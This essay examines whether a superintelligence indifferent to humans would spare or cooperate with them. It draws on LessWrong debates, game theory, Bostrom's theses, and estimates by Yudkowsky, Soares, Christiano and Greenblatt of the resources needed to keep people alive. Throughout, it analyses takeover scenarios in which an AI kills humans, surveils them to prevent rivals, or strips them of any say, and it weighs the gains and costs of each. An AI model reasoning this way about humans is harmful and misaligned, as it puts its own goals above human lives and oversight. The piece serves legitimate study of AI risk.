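# Would cooperating with humans be cheap for a superintelligence, and would the cooperation last?

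## What is the argument that a superintelligence would cooperate with humans?

A superintelligence is an AI agent far more capable than humans at almost every task. Writers on AI disagree about how it would treat humans if its makers had failed to make it care about them at all. Some expect it to take whatever people have that serves its goals. Others expect it to cooperate. Cooperating here means acting so that the other party also does well, even though one could gain, at least for now, by not doing so. It ranges from leaving humans alone, through trading with them, to actively helping them. Defection is taking that gain at the other party's expense.

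The case for cooperation assumes a superintelligence that competently pursues its own goals, not one that is kind. It concludes that such an agent would treat humans well because doing so would take very little from it and would keep benefiting it. Economists have recently built formal models of versions of this argument. Thompson (2025), for example, argues that under fairly weak conditions even an acquisitive superintelligence would hold back from full predation. The basic argument and most of the objections to it had already appeared in a 2010 internet dispute.

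### The 2010 exchange

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) disputed a view held by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "Scary Idea" was that an advanced AI built without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and end up with values that leave no room for humans. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. When readers discussed the essay on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, one of them, Mark Waser, defended the bolder claim that beyond a certain point, intelligence requires empathy, because an agent without it loses too much.

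Another reader asked how much empathy Waser had for an *E. coli* bacterium. He replied that he had none, because he could not play positive-sum games (dealings in which both sides come out ahead) with a bacterium. A superintelligence could play such games with humans. If it destroyed them, it would give up a game of potentially infinite length and value for a modest short-term gain. Waser thought that cooperating with a party that cooperates back requires very little sacrifice, if any, and that it "continues adding utility the longer it goes on", where utility measures how well an outcome serves an agent's goals.

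In the thread on Goertzel's essay, he said that humanity cannot impose sufficient penalties on a sufficiently powerful AI, and that the AI's only loss from destroying humans would be missed opportunities. He added that something bigger and smarter might one day object to the destruction. He granted that if an AI needed the short-term gain badly enough, wiping out humanity would be the intelligent thing to do, unless preserving humanity was its goal. But he doubted that a superintelligence would ever get into that position.

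The replies disputed both what a superintelligence would give up by cooperating and what it would gain. One reader pointed to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which a player who cooperates with a cooperator clearly gives up the extra gain from cheating. Another used the bacterium example to argue against Waser. This reader said that people feel nothing for bacteria partly because bacteria are interchangeable and easy to replace, since anyone who wants more *E. coli* can culture some. A superintelligence that foresaw some use for humans could likewise keep their DNA on file, perhaps slightly modified to make them more pliable. Others said that it could simulate humans for less energy than it takes to keep the human race alive, or could turn the matter in human bodies into computing hardware.

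Waser answered that a rational agent would get humans to do a job if that took fewer resources overall than doing it itself. He asked how many resources it takes to make humans, and whether there is anything markedly more efficient that won't complain or rebel. His opponents thought that an AI that wants paperclips would obviously do better with machines designed to make them. Neither side had figures, so the exchange shows where they disagree but does little to settle it.

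Waser also narrowed his claim in *Intelligence vs Wisdom*, a LessWrong post, accepting that his reasoning did not apply to a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. He thought that an agent with a single goal does not care about the long term, and that an agent with more goals loses more by taking a quick gain. A commenter objected that patience does not depend on the number of goals. An AI whose only goal was to make one paperclip last as long as physics allows would plan across billions of years and put every available resource into the task. The objection seems right, and it removes Waser's reason for expecting patient agents to be considerate.

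Waser was more guarded still in a later work, *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*. He warned that a machine self built without a good blueprint could pose an existential risk to humanity, which leaves much of the responsibility for safety with its designers. He considered whether to give the machine moral emotions that it cannot modify to be a critical design decision.

### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each raises a question that we can try to answer separately.

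| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Cooperating with humans costs a superintelligence a tiny share of the resources it could have. | How much would it cost to keep humans alive and well? Is a tiny cost a reason to pay it? |
| 2. Cooperation brings the superintelligence a benefit, and the benefit grows the longer cooperation lasts. | Could trade with humans keep paying off over time? |
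| 3. Nothing else that the superintelligence could do with humans, or with what they occupy, pays better. | Would a self-interested superintelligence trade with humans, tax them or rob them? |
| 4. So a rational superintelligence cooperates, and keeps cooperating. | When does repeated play make cooperation stable? What happens when the stronger side no longer needs the weaker? |

The fewer resources cooperation takes, the less humans have to give back to make it worthwhile for a superintelligence, but they still have to give back something. Suppose that keeping humans well takes one part in a billion of everything a superintelligence could own. If humans give back more than that, measured by the agent's goals, the agent gains by cooperating. If they give back nothing, cooperating leaves the agent one part in a billion worse off, so it has a better option, which contradicts the third premise.

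Waser's remark about something bigger and smarter offers a different kind of support, because the benefit comes from third parties and humans need not contribute anything. His appeal to the record of evolution and history also differs from the argument from trade. Either argument could succeed even if trade with humans were worthless, and each needs its own evidence.

### The prisoner's dilemma and two meanings of "stable"

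In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a promise. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

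If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You therefore get more by defecting whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Waser's critic had in mind the difference between 5 and 3, the 2 you give up by cooperating with someone you already know will cooperate.

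Waser could fairly say that the number 5 is arbitrary. Suppose a superintelligence gains only 3.001 by robbing a cooperative humanity. The temptation shrinks from 2 to 0.001, but in a single round defection still has the higher payoff in both columns. The temptation's small size matters only when the agent has something to lose later, which is why Waser relied so heavily on the length of the game. In a repeated game, a player who defects today may forfeit the gains of many later rounds.

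The standard game also overstates humans' power by letting both players hurt each other equally. A cooperator's payoff drops from 3 to 0 if their partner stops cooperating. Waser had already conceded that humans have no such power over a strong AI. If humans stop cooperating, the superintelligence loses what they were contributing, which may be a great deal or nothing.

In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a follow-up post, Waser wrote that evolution and history show that cooperation and ethics are "stable attractors". "Stable" has two technical meanings that are easy to confuse. In game theory, where players choose their strategies deliberately, a combination of strategies is stable if no player would gain by being the only one to change. Economists call this an equilibrium. In evolutionary theory, a strategy is stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy cannot displace a population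 that uses it.

With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, since either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. The second sense of stability applies to a large population whose members meet in random pairs and copy themselves in proportion to their payoffs. A rare defector among cooperators earns 5 a meeting while they earn 3, so defectors multiply. Among defectors, who earn 1, a rare cooperator earns 0 and dies out. Cooperation in the one-shot game is therefore stable in neither sense, and anyone who calls it stable has to name what has changed, such as the addition of repetition or punishment.

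The evolutionary meaning also requires a population of competing agents that copy themselves or one another. A world with one superintelligence and no rivals has no such population, so a finding that cooperators outbreed cheats would not directly apply there.

### Why intelligence alone does not settle the matter

Waser began by tying empathy to intelligence. The best-known argument against such a tie is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an extraordinarily skilled agent could use it just to calculate the decimals of pi. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday, who may be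 called irrational but can still plan flawlessly. The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how likely they are, and Bostrom allowed that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. Waser's argument therefore has to work even in the hard case of an indifferent agent, one that gives human welfare no weight, for or against.

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different agents would pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The pursuit of resources bears most directly on humans, who are made of usable matter and might also get in the way. Bostrom argued that even an agent with a modest goal might keep using more resources. An agent that cared only about one small region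 of space could use the rest of the cosmos to build defences for that region. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had 32, unless this interfered with something it valued more. Bostrom did not conclude that every such agent would attack. He granted that promoting human welfare might, in some circumstances, be the best way to calculate pi, and he said that other powerful agents would complicate the analysis in ways not yet well understood. But he warned that an agent cooperating for this reason would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more decimals in a world without humans. This is a stronger objection to the claim that cooperation would last than to the claim that it would happen at all.

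### Benevolence from values and benevolence from incentives

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat humans better. The agent might find it useful to treat them well, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman judged each route either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepared for it.

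The argument rests on a simpler distinction, which Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reported from a talk by Joshua Fox. "Axiomatic" benevolence comes from an agent's own values, while "instrumental" benevolence comes from the capacity of others to monitor, punish and reward it. A shopkeeper may be honest because she would be ashamed to cheat, or because her customers would go elsewhere. She would behave the same way in both cases until her customers had nowhere else to go, when only shame would keep her honest. *Benevolence* (2012), a LessWrong wiki article that Fox edited, applies the point to AI and argues that instrumental benevolence lasts only while humans and the AI have roughly equal power. People who practise benevolence for gain sometimes learn to value it, but the article finds this unlikely in a powerful AI, because changing its goals would make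 its present ones harder to achieve.

Cannon agreed that nobody should count on benevolence to emerge by itself, but he disputed some of the reasoning. Fox had used the human treatment of horses to show how little the strong owe the weak when incentives fail, and Cannon responded by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. That is a fair observation about people, but horses did not gain any new power to reward or punish. Some humans treated them better because they came to care about them, and an indifferent agent lacks the values that would lead it to do the same. Cannon also asked whether a superintelligence could win at chess or make money after destroying the setting in which chess and money exist. Perhaps it could not achieve goals that involve other people, but it could still calculate the decimals of pi without them.

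Waser's argument is wholly instrumental, and it relies on reward because he had given up on punishment by humans. It works only if the indifferent agent keeps wanting something that humans can provide or withhold, and cannot get it more easily elsewhere. The weaker party's leverage is what it can withhold from the stronger or the loss it can impose, and the two sides of the 2010 thread were largely arguing about how much leverage humans would have.

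### Three outcomes that "cooperation" can mean

Even if the argument succeeds and a superintelligence cooperates, humans could end up in very different positions. They might merely survive, as living people rather than as stored DNA. They might be at least as well off as they were before AI. Or they might keep a say in their own future, with the power to refuse, change course and have their decisions count.

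None of these guarantees the next. People confined to a small reserve survive but live worse than before. People whom a superintelligence houses, feeds and cures may be richer than any earlier generation and still decide nothing of importance. A commenter on *Intelligence vs Wisdom* imagined an AI, meant to be friendly, that judges existing humans not good enough at being the people they want to be and builds a new race of humans from scratch, all with excellent lives. It lets the existing humans "hang around" but gives them no part in the paradise. The commenter asked whether this would be a success or a failure, and expected opinion to divide. The existing humans survive and might be no poorer than before, but they no longer have any say in where the world is going.

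Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, centred his case for concern on the loss of that say, arguing that highly capable agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans. Such an agent might gain that power without killing anyone. Even if cooperation took few resources and benefited the superintelligence, that would do little to rule this out. A superintelligence that valued what humans produce would have a reason to keep them alive and productive, and perhaps content, but no evident reason to let them overrule it. If they might use their power to end the arrangement, it would have some reason to take that power away.

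## How much would it cost to keep humans alive and well?

The first premise of the argument is that cooperating with humans would take a tiny share of the resources a superintelligence could have. Several people have estimated this share, including some who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, and they mostly agree that it is tiny. They disagree about what those resources would be used for and how likely the share is to stay small.

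### Earth's share of the sunlight

An agent that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement that engineers call a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless the agent left a gap for it. To price the gap, imagine a sphere centred on the Sun, just large enough for Earth to sit on its surface. All the Sun's light passes through that sphere, whose area is 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr², where r is Earth's radius. With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, Earth's share is

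πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI is the former Singularity Institute). He compares leaving the gap to the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky accepts that the price is small and denies that this is any reason to pay it, which is a separate question.

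Keeping the gap pointed at Earth is harder than the calculation suggests. Objects nearer the Sun orbit faster, so collectors inside Earth's orbit keep overtaking Earth, and a hole among them would drift out of line. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares raise this problem in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If each collector can steer, or turn edge-on whenever it would shade Earth, the gap still takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sphere. If the collectors can do neither, the agent has to leave open the whole ring that Earth's sunlight sweeps through in a year. The ring has an area of 2πd × 2r, which is r/d of the sphere, or 43 parts in a million, almost 100,000 times the area of the moving gap. Even the ring works only if the pressure of sunlight holds the collectors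 up against the Sun's gravity, because every free orbit round the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per revolution.

The collectors would also eventually give off most of the energy they take in as infrared. If they sent it out evenly in all directions, Earth would get about as much energy from this infrared as it now gets from sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. Doubling the energy Earth receives would warm it by roughly 50 °C, so Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent would have to aim its waste heat carefully. They think it could probably preserve Earth, but with some effort.

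People need much less energy than Earth receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts. The table compares that with two larger figures from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021).

| What the agent leaves for humans | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that eight billion bodies burn | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 parts in a million billion |
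| Energy that humanity controls today | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3 parts in a hundred thousand billion |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 5 parts in ten billion |

The top row is a minimum. It leaves out the light needed to grow food, which is far more energy than the food contains, and the energy for everything people do apart from staying alive. It also assumes a constant population. If the number of people grew by 1 percent a year, their bodies alone would need all of Earth's sunlight after about 1,250 years and all of the Sun's output after about 3,400. The energy needed would therefore stay small only if human numbers were limited, and someone would have to enforce that limit.

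### The cost of delay

A superintelligence that kept humans alive would probably lose more from delay than from leaving them sunlight. In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing humans. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. The AI starts out on Earth, where the fastest way to grow is to build factories and power plants regardless of their effect on the climate. Keeping Earth livable means growing more slowly for a while.

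An industry that gave off 1 percent as much heat as Earth receives from the Sun would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. That is around 170 times the power humanity controls today, so an industry that started at today's size would reach it after seven or eight doublings. To keep growing after that, the agent would have to expand in space or let Earth heat up further.

A delay in setting out from here would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Ord calculates that a signal sent now at the speed of light could eventually reach everything within 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as roughly one part in 5 billion. Of the some 20 billion galaxies within reach, about three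 become unreachable each year.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 part in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in a billion |
| 50 million years | 1 percent |

Christiano's range thus corresponds to a delay of two days to five years, which includes his own guess of nearer a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thought that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually have. Neither of them modelled the delay, so the month is an informed guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the guess were too low by a factor of ten, the loss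 would still be below a billionth. Christiano also remarked that views like MIRI's, on which AI advances much faster, imply a delay of hours or days.

In absolute terms, a month's delay forfeits about a quarter of a galaxy, which is more than ten billion stars on Ord's figures. Thousands of stars slip out of reach every second, so such an agent would lose less by giving humans the whole Sun for good than by being delayed a thousandth of a second. Sunlight might matter more while the agent was still using it to power its expansion. But if growth is proportional to power, the moving gap would delay a century-long project by less than two seconds, and even the ring would delay it by only a day and a half.

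These sums assume that the agent can use distant galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation spanning the stars could launch the colonisation of the entire reachable universe relatively easily. If they are wrong and the agent never leaves the solar system, a year's delay still wastes about one part in five billion, because the Sun has around five billion years of steady burning left. The gap for Earth would then waste more than a year's delay, about as much as a little over two years' delay. Ord's rate also relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Without that acceleration, delay would waste less.

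### Earth, shelters or uploads

The agent could keep people alive with fewer resources than it would need to preserve their planet. Greenblatt considered three ways to do this. The agent could spare Earth from catastrophic environmental damage, move people into shelters and then boil the oceans, or scan people's brains and run them as uploads (digital copies of their minds).

| Option | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Equivalent delay at Ord's rate |
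|---|---|---|
| Earth preserved | Probably under one part in a billion | Under 5 years |
| People in shelters | Less than preserving Earth | Probably under a month |
| People as uploads | Perhaps one part in a trillion, or less | About 2 days |

Running people as uploads would save surprisingly little energy compared with keeping their bodies alive. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used an estimate that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from one star, and estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. On those figures, eight billion uploads would need about 8 parts in 10¹⁶ of the star's computing power. Eight billion bodies would need 20 parts in 10¹⁶ of a star's energy. Uploading would mostly save time, since scanning people should be quicker than building them somewhere to live. The agent could also store the scans and never run them.

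The resources required therefore depend on which outcome we have in mind. People on a preserved Earth could be about as well off as they were before AI. Shelters guarantee survival, but the AI would decide how well people live in them. People disagree about whether an upload is a survivor, and Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would not accept it on reflection. The estimate of a trillionth covers only uploading, which many people would refuse.

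### The cost of guarding against humans

Another reason for an indifferent AI to kill humans, according to Soares, is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thought taking humans apart would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, especially as they would be trying to fool the monitors. A commenter replied that several superintelligent police for every person would use little energy compared with the people themselves.

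That may be optimistic, but the guards would still need few resources. Suppose each person has ten of them, and each guard needs a thousand times the computing power of a human brain. On Bostrom's figures, all the guards together would use 8 parts in a trillion of one star's capacity. That is thousands of times what human bodies need, but still negligible for an agent with even one star.

The greater expected loss comes from threats the guards might miss. To a patient agent that wants as many resources as it can get, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as the certain loss of a billionth, or five years' delay. The remaining risk is less bad than a month's delay only if the chance that humans ever ruin the agent's plans is below one in 60 billion. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have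 much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being "seriously inconvenienced by humanity". He may well be right about an agent that is already secure across many star systems. But nobody has a model precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk here, and the difference is equivalent to thousands of years of delay.

This arrangement takes few resources, but it does not give humans a say in their future. Guards watch every person and control every computer to stop humans from building anything that might challenge the agent.

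### When the cost is large

All of this assumes a patient agent. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, written δ, which is the fraction of its value a payoff keeps if it comes one period later. An agent with a δ of 0.95 a year loses 1 − 0.95^(1/12) of its total value, about 0.4 percent, by putting everything off for a month. This is about 250 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Greenblatt warned that a very small motive to spare humans might not be enough if a month's delay lost the agent much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of about a thousandth of a percent a year is enough to reach that level, so an agent that most economists would call extremely patient could still lose much more than that by waiting.

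An impatient agent would also have little use for distant galaxies, since even at the speed of light it would take 30 billion years to reach half of them. It would care about what it could use soon, which means Earth. Greenblatt found this somewhat reassuring, because such an agent has less to gain from a takeover that takes time and more reason to accept a deal from humans. Leaving Earth alone can be a large sacrifice for a patient agent too, if its goal concerns Earth in particular. Christiano's example is an AI that wants to turn the planet into a giant data centre.

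Competition greatly adds to what an AI gives up by keeping humans alive and well. Suppose two equally matched AIs are expanding and will eventually divide everything in proportion to the size of their industries. Only one of them pauses for a month to move people into shelters.

| Situation of the AI that pauses for a month | What the pause costs it |
|---|---|
| Sole ruler, patient | 1 part in 60 billion |
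| One of two AIs, industry doubling every year | Its share falls from 50 to 48.6 percent |
| One of two AIs, industry doubling every month | Its share falls from 50 to 33 percent |
| One of two AIs, and the larger takes everything | All of it |

In the third row, an AI that pauses gives up ten billion times as much as a sole ruler would, although the humans, the shelters and the month's delay are the same. The AIs together lose almost nothing, since whatever one gives up the other takes. Christiano thought that this kind of conflict, in which a few days' lead can decide who gets most of the resources, was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doubted there would be a long fight over resources, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the first row applies, and the AI loses little by pausing. The loss would also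 be smaller if the rivals could agree to pause together and check that they had both done so, because neither would then fall behind. But they might just as well agree to divide everything between themselves and leave humans out.

An AI can lose the most by sparing people before any AI has won. An AI that is not yet dominant risks failing altogether, and if sparing people lowers its chance of success by one percentage point, it loses, in expectation, 1 percent of everything it hopes to gain. At Ord's rate, this equals 50 million years of delay. Bostrom made the same comparison about humanity's prospects, estimating that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A weak AI might kill large numbers of people because it had no surer way to stop them from resisting, or because it had made threats and had to carry them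 out.

It is less clear that killing people would help an AI take over. A massacre can provoke a response that a gradual takeover would avoid, and Greenblatt suggested that an AI might do better by killing fewer people, for instance to keep human allies through a transitional period. He thought the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. In the cases where industrial expansion did not wipe everyone out, he roughly guessed that the takeover would kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. He expected a weaker AI to kill more people, since it would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing.

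## Is a tiny cost a reason to pay it?

Sparing humans would probably take a billionth or less of what a patient superintelligence could own, but the superintelligence may have no reason to give up even that. People who broadly agree on how small this share is disagree about whether a superintelligence would have a reason to give it up, and their estimates of how many of us would die after an AI takeover range from about half to nearly everyone.

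### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky observes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that Bernard Arnault doesn't give a stranger $77, though he has $170 billion and wouldn't notice the loss. If he bought a $77 cookie, it would be almost entirely because he wanted it, rather than because he could easily afford it. Even if he spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more possible things to spend $77 on than that, so any particular stranger would probably still get nothing.

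Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault may give plenty to charity. He is only rebutting the argument, popular with people who want to speed AI up, that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. An AI that leaves a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth has slightly less energy for everything else it wants. If nothing it wants depends on the gap, it will close it. I can't see anything wrong with this reasoning for an indifferent agent.

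The analogy only works if the AI always has a use for more resources. If every superintelligence stopped at a few gigawatts, none of them would need Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky expects at least some to have a goal that more resources always advance. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a successor that isn't lazy, because that would take the least effort. And if training gives an AI a hundred jumbled goals, he thinks more energy will probably always help with one of them. His opponents can use that last point too, since an AI with that many goals has many chances to end up with one about people.

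### Soares's indifferent AI

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He disputed the suggestion that it might leave Earth alone and mine asteroids, arguing that it doesn't have to choose. It can take the Sun's energy and also burn the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. He recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day.

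If that held for the whole planet, all life on Earth would yield as much energy as the Sun puts out in 0.4 milliseconds. That energy would be worth a little to an AI that already had the Sun, and far more to one still running on power stations built by humans. Soares's other reason, that people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival, also applies to an AI that is indifferent to people.

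Several readers objected that real AIs might care about us a little. Soares answered that he had only meant to show what follows if they don't care at all, and that the case for expecting humans to die also needs an argument that they won't care.

### How little caring would be enough

Christiano replied to *But why would the AI kill us?* that the size of the gain does matter. If killing everyone gains the AI no more than a billionth of its resources, almost any preference it has about humans, for or against, will outweigh that gain.

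His point and Yudkowsky's are compatible. Write *c* for the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing humans. Write *k* for the value it places on their survival, as a share of the value it could get from everything it could own. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, the AI spares humans when

*k* > *c*

A small *c* doesn't give an AI a reason to spare humans, but it means that a very weak reason is enough. An indifferent agent has a *k* of zero, so it never spares them, however small *c* becomes. But if *c* is a billionth, a *k* of two billionths is enough.

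Christiano doubts that many minds would have a *k* of exactly zero. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that on avoiding the deaths of strangers, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Trained minds are also likely to have messy preferences, and an AI will have met humans, learned from them and owed its existence to them. He could see putting the chance that an AI cares slightly about humans as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10. In a later exchange with Soares, he estimated that humans give well over a millionth of their resources to respecting the wishes of weaker creatures. An AI a thousand times less considerate would still give more than a billionth.

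Yudkowsky regards human kindness as the product of a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of living among allies. Christiano thought a long list made kindness less of a fluke, because if ten separate causes each add a little, a species that misses a few will still have the others. That is right if the causes are independent, but most of those on the list come from evolving as a social animal, so an AI could lack those all at once. It would have other possible sources of kindness, including its imitation of people and the rewards it gets in training for treating them well, but nobody knows how well these would substitute for the missing ones.

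Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano points out that evolution made humans slightly kind without anyone intending it. Both could be right, because human kindness has not yet had to survive a vast increase in intelligence.

### From slight caring to a slight share

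An AI that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily leave them a small share of the resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research offered an example. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader thought it would slow its expansion to keep people alive. But on Ord's figures, a month's delay puts more than ten billion stars out of reach, so the AI would wait for only about half an hour. It would give humans the Sun if they could get out of its way within that time.

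The same feelings would be enough in an AI that expected to own only one galaxy, because eight million stars are more than a hundred-thousandth of the stars in a galaxy. When an AI cares about humans by a fixed amount like this, humans do worse the more the AI stands to gain elsewhere.

An AI that shares out its budget behaves differently. Suppose it chooses the share *x* to spend on humans so as to make

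*a* log *x* + (1 − *a*) log (1 − *x*)

as large as possible, where *a* is the weight it gives them. The best choice is *x* = *a*, whatever its wealth. With a weight of a billionth it spends a billionth, even when a billionth means several galaxies. The logarithms do the work here, because they make the first few resources spent on any goal worth much more than later ones.

Greenblatt has this second kind of caring in mind, or something like a rule against killing. He said in discussion that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He also conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep the people who already exist. One critic thought it bizarre to expect a superintelligence to ignore how much it could do with a billionth of the universe. This objection doesn't seem to answer the rule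 against killing, since an AI could follow such a rule and still recognize how much it was giving up. But it is a fair challenge to anyone who treats a proportional share as the default.

An AI that prefers to cooperate with humans might still never act on that preference. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main business. He thinks it is plausible but unlikely that AIs would fail in this way, since they might be better able than people to attend to minor aims during a huge industrial expansion.

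### Actual people, or something the AI likes better

An AI that likes having humans around might like other things even more, including improved humans. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this possibility in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the AI to human conservationists, who might well remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make changes too.

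Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's preference for "free people getting what they want" would turn out as well as it sounds. The AI might grant every wish that fits within a small resource budget, including a wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They offer these as examples rather than forecasts, and conclude that caring about humans in a way humans would welcome is a narrow target.

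Christiano thinks they make the target too narrow. Most people trying to help a weaker species would try something else if they found that it hated the help. They wouldn't need a complete theory of what the species would want after ideal reflection to see that it didn't want to die. Soares accepted that this had some force. He said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an unfriendly AI to keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, rather than kill them. Greenblatt would consider much of that death, since he counts as death any change made without informed consent that a person would consider as bad as dying.

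A lot depends on whether the AI cares about a kind of thing or about particular individuals. If it wants there to be happy humans, it can replace us with happier ones. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that AIs might instead pick up from human culture a respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would have no wish to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who already existed. It would still respect those boundaries if it could make better humans, because they belong to the existing ones. This respect would also leave people freer than a fondness for humans would.

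### Faint hostility

A small preference against humans would be slightly easier to act on than a small preference for them, because killing people would save the AI the resources needed to spare them. If *k* were as likely to be negative as positive, and almost always much larger than a billionth in size, the AI would spare humans about half the time. Christiano's argument about resources therefore also requires a reason to expect the AI to favor humans.

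Training might give an AI a reason to cooperate, since developers reward AIs for being useful and pleasant to people. But training also makes humans unusually prominent in an AI's goals, and Redwood Research's notes describe how that could go wrong. An AI might learn a proxy for what its developers wanted and end up wanting to do something dreadful to people. Someone might also threaten to harm humans to extort others, and have the AI carry out the threat. Greenblatt thinks hostile motives are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans alive today. He estimates an 8 percent chance that such motives cause mass death.

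### Horses and nature reserves

The history of horses suggests what happens to creatures that stop being useful. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, also on the book's website, reports that the horse population fell by 80 percent or more from its peak around 1910. An 80 percent fall among eight billion humans would kill 6.4 billion. Some horses were kept because they still had work to do or had owners who loved them. If people had been able to buy artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride, even fewer real ones would be left.

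This supports Soares on what happens when usefulness ends, but it is weaker evidence against Christiano. A horse needs hay, land and attention, so mild fondness isn't enough to make most people keep one. If keeping a horse took a billionth of an owner's income, mild fondness would save a great many. People also still keep some horses because they like them, even though they no longer need them, but a superintelligence may not like humans in the same way.

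Nature reserves seem to be a better example for Christiano's argument. The forum post *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* says that 18.43 percent of the world is now in nature preserves, and that the world is struggling to reach its target of 30 percent by 2030. Even the current share is more than 100 million times the share that a superintelligence would have to give up for us. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that the human taste for conservation is a "weird contingent drive", and that AIs will have strange drives of their own.

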